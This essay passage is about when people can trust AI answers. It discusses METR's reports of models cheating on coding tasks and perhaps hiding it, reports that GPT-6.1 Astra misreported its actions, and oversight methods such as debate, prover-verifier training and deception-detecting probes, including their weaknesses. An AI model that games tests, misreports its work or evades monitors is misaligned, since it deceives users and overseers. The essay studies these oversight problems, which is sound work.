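This is the diamond problem on a small scale. An automatic scorer receives a correct output whether the model solved the problem or copied the answer, much as the viewer sees a diamond whether or not it is there. Unlike the viewer, METR could look at how the model produced its output. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

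METR found the discovery partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of misbehaviour, which suggests that it would notice worse ones. But METR said it might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This follows from the same arithmetic as the thousand tablets, because we would expect a clean record both from a model that has stopped cheating and from one that cheats only where nobody will notice.

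Reports about a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, concern false statements more directly. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October 2026 release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some of them Astra did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Astra did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. Without the tests or the rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how large the difference was. But users often can't check a model's account of its own work, or don't have time to.

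Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's tests capture deception and similar behaviour, so outsiders may soon be able to say more about those tests.

All this makes selective behaviour a live possibility in Frances's sense, because people in a position to judge have reasons to take it seriously. But we can't use this evidence to estimate how likely such behaviour is with the tablets. Most of it comes from models doing programming tasks, and a model that cheats on a coding test may still be accurate about the tablets. Researchers also can't fully measure how often models deceive, because they can count only the cases they detect. A low count could mean that there is little deception or that they are missing most of it.

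### When is it reasonable to defer to an AI system?

People often accept claims from doctors and engineers that they can't check, and some philosophers think people can reasonably treat AI answers the same way. Lange (2025) begins *Epistemic Deference to AI* with the strongest version of this idea, which he calls *AI preemptionism*. On this view, if a system is reliably better than you in some domain, you should replace your own reasons with its answer rather than add it to them.

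The case for deferring to an AI system is simple arithmetic. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 95 per cent of the time, you are right 70 per cent of the time, and your mistakes are independent of its mistakes. You will disagree with it and be right on 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5 per cent of questions, and disagree and be wrong on 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5 per cent. So when you disagree, the system is right about eight times in nine, and overruling it would on average make you right less often.

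But your own opinion still carries information. When you and the system agree, the system's answer is right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when you disagree. If you discard your reasons, you can't tell which situation you are in. Lange also objects to preemptionism on the grounds that you may have noticed something the system didn't take into account, and that if the system gives no reasons, you are left with none.

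He therefore proposes that a system's answer should count heavily but remain one reason among others. On his view, you would defer by default to a system with an established advantage, unless the question lies outside the domain where people have validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or you have evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

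This is sensible advice about a system that reads X-rays, which is close to Lange's own example of a system that might qualify. When an answer can't be checked, the advice depends almost entirely on how the domain is described, because a system that errs only where nobody can check will show no recurring errors, and usually no other authority will be able to contradict it. The archaeologists should defer if the validated domain is "translating ancient tablets", but not if it is "translating ancient tablets in known scripts". Lange's rule doesn't settle which description is right, and to choose between them the archaeologists would already need to know whether the track record transfers. But he says few current systems meet his requirements, so in practice he would probably tell them not to defer.

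Another position requires only reliability. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek called it *computational reliabilism* and developed it for computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Lange cites later work by Durán and Karin Jongsma on medical AI for the claim that trust depends on whether the outputs are reliable and doesn't necessarily require transparency. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) favour a similar view in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. On their view, a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

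This view is attractive because it is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, even though few people can explain how it works. But reliability belongs to a *kind* of process, and one answer comes from many kinds at once. The receipt for the goats came from a process of translating tablets, which may be right 99 times in 100. It also came from the narrower process of translating tablets that nobody can read, which may never be right. Reliabilists have to say which process counts, and philosophers have pressed them on this since long before language models existed. If the narrower process counts, the archaeologists may be justified in believing the translation, but they can't find out whether they are. Marchal and colleagues also want trustworthy systems to have demonstrable competence and falsifiability, and an uncheckable answer seems to offer little of either.

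Other writers think it is a mistake to speak of deferring to AI at all. When a witness tells you that the bridge is open, she presents herself as believing it and takes some responsibility for being right, so you can blame her if she is lying. Marchal and colleagues note that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions as people do. On that view, a system's output is not testimony, though it may look like it. Paaßen and colleagues describe a related view, that genuine trust is possible only between persons. On this view, we can only rely on machines, and it would be a mistake to feel betrayed by a car.

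In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a language model as repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, by a process that doesn't distinguish true continuations from false ones. When the output is true, they think, either likely text happened to match the facts or some external mechanism constrained it. They coin the word *Epistemia* for the condition of people who mistake plausibility for knowledge and feel that they know something without having done any work to judge it.

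They are surely right that fluency is no sign of truth, and the archaeologists should give no weight to how confident the translation sounds. But their account makes the thousand correct tablets hard to explain. If nothing in the system distinguished true translations from false ones, such a long run of correct translations would be an extraordinary coincidence, unless the answers were already in its training text. Even if a system's output isn't testimony, it can still be evidence, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature although the thermometer has no beliefs.

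Someone who has tested a thermometer in ice and in boiling water can reasonably believe it when it reads 25 degrees, even if she has never checked it at that temperature, because she knows roughly why it works. The liquid expands as it warms, in the same way whether or not anyone is checking. The archaeologists have no comparable explanation of why a system that is right about Latin should also be right about a script with no known translations.

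## How can people check an AI's answer without redoing the work?

Suppose an AI system tells you that 8,051 is not prime. You could take its word for it or look for a divisor yourself. But if it adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and it no longer matters where the answer came from. Computer scientists call extra information like this a *certificate*. The archaeologists' translation came without one, so they had to decide whether to trust the system. Most ways of checking an AI's answer fall somewhere between these two cases.

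### A counterexample in 216 characters

In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller set out what became the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps that move each point of space by a polynomial formula, which uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point, and is negative if the map also turns shapes into their mirror images. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial formula will send every point back to where it started.

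In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Hindustan Times' *We taught machines to generate answers* gives its length as 216 characters. The formula, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reprints, sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

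1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check the answer, you first work out the determinant, which takes some algebra and comes to −2 everywhere. Then you look for two points that land in the same place, because no formula could send that place back to both. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 and the other two are 0, so the point lands on (−1/4, 0, 0). The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) land there too.

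In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle. They also extended it to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They make no claim about two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open.

A couple of days after the counterexample was announced, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source. Anyone who has checked the algebra can ignore this denial, just as they could have ignored an assurance that the counterexample was correct. They rely on their own algebra, or a computer's, rather than on Claude.

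### A proof that takes nine people to digest

Few answers are this easy to check. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a plain square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. More exactly, he thought that for any positive number ε, the best possible count would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

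An internal model at OpenAI disproved this in May 2026. Its proof constructs arrangements of n points, for larger and larger n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 (OpenAI, 2026). The proof didn't give a value for δ, but *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02.

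You can't check this result by plugging in a few points. According to Hindustan Times, the model's output ran to about 125 pages, and nine outside mathematicians wrote a 19-page companion to make it understandable.

The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), explains how the proof extends Erdős's idea. Erdős used a grid of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of richer number systems, each of which forms a higher-dimensional grid, and then flattened the grids onto the plane. For this to produce enough pairs, certain primes have to split into many factors in the new systems without the grids becoming too sparse. Number theorists had already proved that suitable systems exist. The model's proof controlled many primes at once, but Sawin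 noticed that one was enough.

The mathematicians checked the proof partly by finding a shorter one. Daniel Litt, who knew this kind of number theory, quickly convinced himself that the original was correct. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because the digested argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

None of this required the model to be reliable. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the model solved the problem in only about half of its attempts, even with the largest computing budget. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* adds that outside experts had seen only an edited version of its reasoning, not its original output. Facts like these would matter a great deal with the tablets, but they don't affect whether a proof is valid.

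Most people can't follow algebraic number theory, so they have to trust the nine mathematicians. That still lets them check the answer without relying on the system, which they couldn't do with the receipt for the goats. But the check isn't wholly independent of OpenAI, because the company chose which mathematicians to ask.

A valid proof shows that its theorem is true, but it doesn't establish other claims, such as whether the result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that the model had found existing solutions he didn't know about. The solutions could all have been correct, but the announcement was still wrong because they weren't new.

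### Proofs that a program can check

A computer can also check a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out a theorem and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if the rest of the software has errors or whoever wrote the proof is dishonest, a false step won't get through unless the kernel has a flaw. You also need to trust the computer the kernel runs on, as Thompson's corrupted compiler showed. Checking the same result with a second, unrelated program makes a shared flaw less likely. People checked the Jacobian counterexample this way, in both Lean and Isabelle.

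Proofs written this way are long. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an automated system turned the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The researchers let it assume two older theorems without formal proof, and checked by hand that its statements of them matched the original sources. Another AI system, Aleph Prover, used about 33,000 lines and relied on the same two theorems.

These assumptions can be easy to miss. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", which lets a writer leave a gap in a proof and fill it later. The formal proof of the unit distance result contains no "sorry", but it still relies on two theorems that it doesn't prove. When OpenAI released ten further results with Lean proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. To reach that conclusion, a reader also has to check the list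 of assumptions.

The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A larger question is whether that statement says what people meant. The Lean version of *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* specifies that distance means ordinary straight-line distance. Mathematicians sometimes use another measure, which takes the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. With that measure, the conjecture is easy to disprove. If half the points lie on a short vertical line and the other half on an identical line one unit to the right, every point on the left is exactly one unit from every point on the right, so 100 points give 2,500 pairs. Lean would accept a proof based on this example if the statement used that measure, but the proof wouldn't address Erdős's problem.

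Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that checking the translation of the August results means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. However, the release described its review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents did the reviewing. Skipping human review is risky here because a system rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts may learn to choose statements that are easier to prove, and only someone who understands the original problem will notice.

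### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them might contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half were published without full verification.

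Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more. It found the problems in its own audit, so we can infer little about how many of the 722 papers are wrong from the three withdrawn so far. Lean's kernel would normally catch a sign error in a formal proof.

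Outside checking had barely begun when these reports appeared. Mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

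The papers with Lean proofs therefore take a reader much less work to check than the others do. For a paper without one, she has to find an expert willing to read it or rely on the model's track record. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also co-wrote the unit distance companion, warned that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. If she is right, an expert's first impression of an AI's proof is less reliable than it used to be.

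### Making two systems argue

Many questions, such as whether a contract contains an unfair clause, have no formal proof. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards whichever system wins. A debater can point to a flaw in its opponent's argument, the opponent has to defend that step, and the dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check. For example, if one system says that the contract lets the landlord raise the rent at any time, the other can reply that clause 14 limits increases to once a year. The judge can then check clause 14 without reading the whole sixty-page contract.

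Debate relies on the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Irving and his colleagues showed that, in an idealised model where both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle the same wide range of problems as an interactive proof, but real debaters and judges are less dependable.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it. Weaker AI models acting as judges scored 76 and 48 per cent.

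This is a big improvement, but the judges had quotation-checking software that neither debater could corrupt. They also lacked only information, whereas people checking a very capable system may not understand the information even when they see it. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using AI judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with advice from a single system arguing for an assigned answer. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the judge was only a weaker reasoner.

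Human judges may also start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with differing views of Covid-19 to judge factual claims about it. The judges were more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing from one.

Debate is known to fail when a dishonest debater offers an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of which is false, and neither side can find the false one. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of that length. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their form of debate, one system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how probable each of them is. The researchers prove that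 an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. The theorem is about idealised players, and we don't yet know how often real arguments meet the condition.

*Prover-verifier* training uses adversarial training to make a model's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested it on school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles, rewarding the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. Over repeated rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people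 to check in a limited time, while the sneaky ones became harder for people to catch. The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to be right.

The experimenters needed to know the correct answers to train the verifier and to score the debates. The 88 per cent success rate is a track record on stories that somebody has read, so applying it to questions that nobody can answer raises the same difficulty as the thousand tablets. The method also depends on the two systems being real opponents. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw, in which case neither will point it out.

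### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from different companies may help with this less than using different compilers helped Wheeler, because the models have mostly learned from the same books and websites. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

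Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of such questions. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 10 per cent of all questions, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. They are then both right on 70 per cent of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 6 per cent. An answer they agree on is right only 92 per cent of the time, so their shared answers are wrong about four times as often as they would be if the mistakes were independent.

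In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models grading other models' answers give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. They also found that mistakes are becoming more alike as models become more capable, so this kind of check may be getting less reliable just as people need it more.

Models can agree because they are right. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the unit distance problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. The match is mild evidence that the construction is correct, but the number theory behind it was in the published literature, which both models had presumably learned from. It is also a single case, and the researchers knew a counterexample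 existed when they chose the problem. The published proof is much better evidence for the construction than the match.

A model's disagreement needs the same caution. When the writer in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". It may be right, but Claude was equally unwilling to believe a counterexample that anybody can check with fractions. When two models contradict each other, that is mainly a reason to look for a better check.

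### Can a probe tell what a system believes?

Instead of asking another system, one could look inside the first. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and computes its answer from them. If it produces a false statement while its activations in some way register that the statement is false, a suitable instrument might detect this. (The model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it has become weaker evidence in recent models, which often consider in it whether someone is testing them.)

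The usual instrument is a *linear probe*. Researchers give the model thousands of statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and record the activations h for each one. They then look for a list of weights w and a number b that make the following formula come out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

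Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Once researchers have fixed the weights, they can apply the formula to a statement the probe has never seen.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's internal activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), they reported that it was right about 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that similar classifiers often failed on simple variations, such as statements containing "not". A classifier that had found the model's representation of truth should also work on statements like "Paris is not in Japan".

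More recent probes do better. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers, then tested them on more realistic cases, including one in which a model conceals insider trading. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the probes caught between 95 and 99 per cent of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

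Suppose those rates held elsewhere, with the probe catching 95 per cent of deceptive answers, the lower figure, and that one answer in 1,000 was deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the honest ones. About 9 per cent of the flagged answers would be deceptive, so a flag would be a poor basis for accusing a system of lying. An unflagged answer would have only about one chance in 20,000 of being deceptive, which would be a fairly good reason to believe it.

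But we can't assume the rates hold elsewhere. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and test it on others, and they can label only what they already know. Like the reporter in the diamond thought experiment, the probe may therefore have learned to detect what a well-informed person would believe instead of what is true. Researchers could instead look, without labels, for a pattern that always assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, but a consistent set of false beliefs would pass that test too.

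A probe also can't help when the system is mistaken. If the system has misread a sign on the tablet and its activations represent the sale of goats as a fact, even a perfect probe will classify its answer as sincere. It would be useful for the archaeologists to know that the system isn't lying, but they still wouldn't know whether the goats were sold.

### Is there a limit on every checker?

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue that no future technique could be a complete solution, and present a theorem to this effect. One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each delivered at a fixed rate, in as little time as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division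 between the two is correct.

Checking whether two rates are equal is easy when they are written as fractions. But a rate can also be given as a program that prints its digits forever. If two such programs have both printed 0.5000000 so far, the rates may be equal, or they may differ at the trillionth digit. No method can decide, for every pair of such programs, whether the two numbers are the same.

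Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for some collections of problems like this, a program can answer every problem correctly if each comes in one fixed wording. But a program that accepts every equivalent wording and always gives an answer will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has.

Checking the answers is even harder than producing them. Suppose the checker is given a correct solution, "use only the first treatment", and the AI's answer was "use only the second". The AI's answer is also correct exactly when the two rates are equal, so the checker again has to compare endless digits. Randomness doesn't help, because no randomised checker can have a better than even chance of being correct on every input.

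The theorem assumes that the AI is an ordinary computer program, that questions can be of any length, and that the AI must always answer. The first assumption is hard to dispute, but the other two limit the result. The authors show how to construct a question that defeats a given AI, but it is slightly longer than the AI's own program, which for a large language model would mean many gigabytes of text. They note that shorter questions may also defeat it. Being right "on every input" is also a demanding standard. The theorem rules out a guarantee for each question, not a good average, so a debate judge who is right 88 per cent of the time on average does not contradict it. The authors' statement that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" therefore sounds more sweeping than what they prove.

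They also show that letting the system give up avoids the result. For the same problems, there is a program that runs for a set number of minutes and then either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or outputs "I don't know". Similarly, Lean accepts a result when it has a complete proof, but doesn't treat the result as false when it has none.

### Questions that stay out of reach

Suppose a government asks an AI system whether a proposed treaty will still keep the peace in 2075. The system can't attach a certificate, because nothing that exists today settles the matter. A debate could expose mistakes in any checkable parts of its reasoning, such as a quotation from the treaty or a sum about military budgets. But when the debaters turn to how some future government will respond to a crisis, the judge has nothing to check their claims against. Several models might agree because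 they were all trained on the same histories. A probe could show at most that the system is reporting its actual forecast.

The government could test the system on forecasts for next month and see how often it is right. It would then have to assume that skill at predicting a month ahead carries over to fifty years, and there is little evidence to test that assumption, because a fifty-year forecast takes fifty years to check. Advice is even harder to check. If the government signs the treaty because the system predicts a war without it, nobody will observe what would have happened if it hadn't signed.
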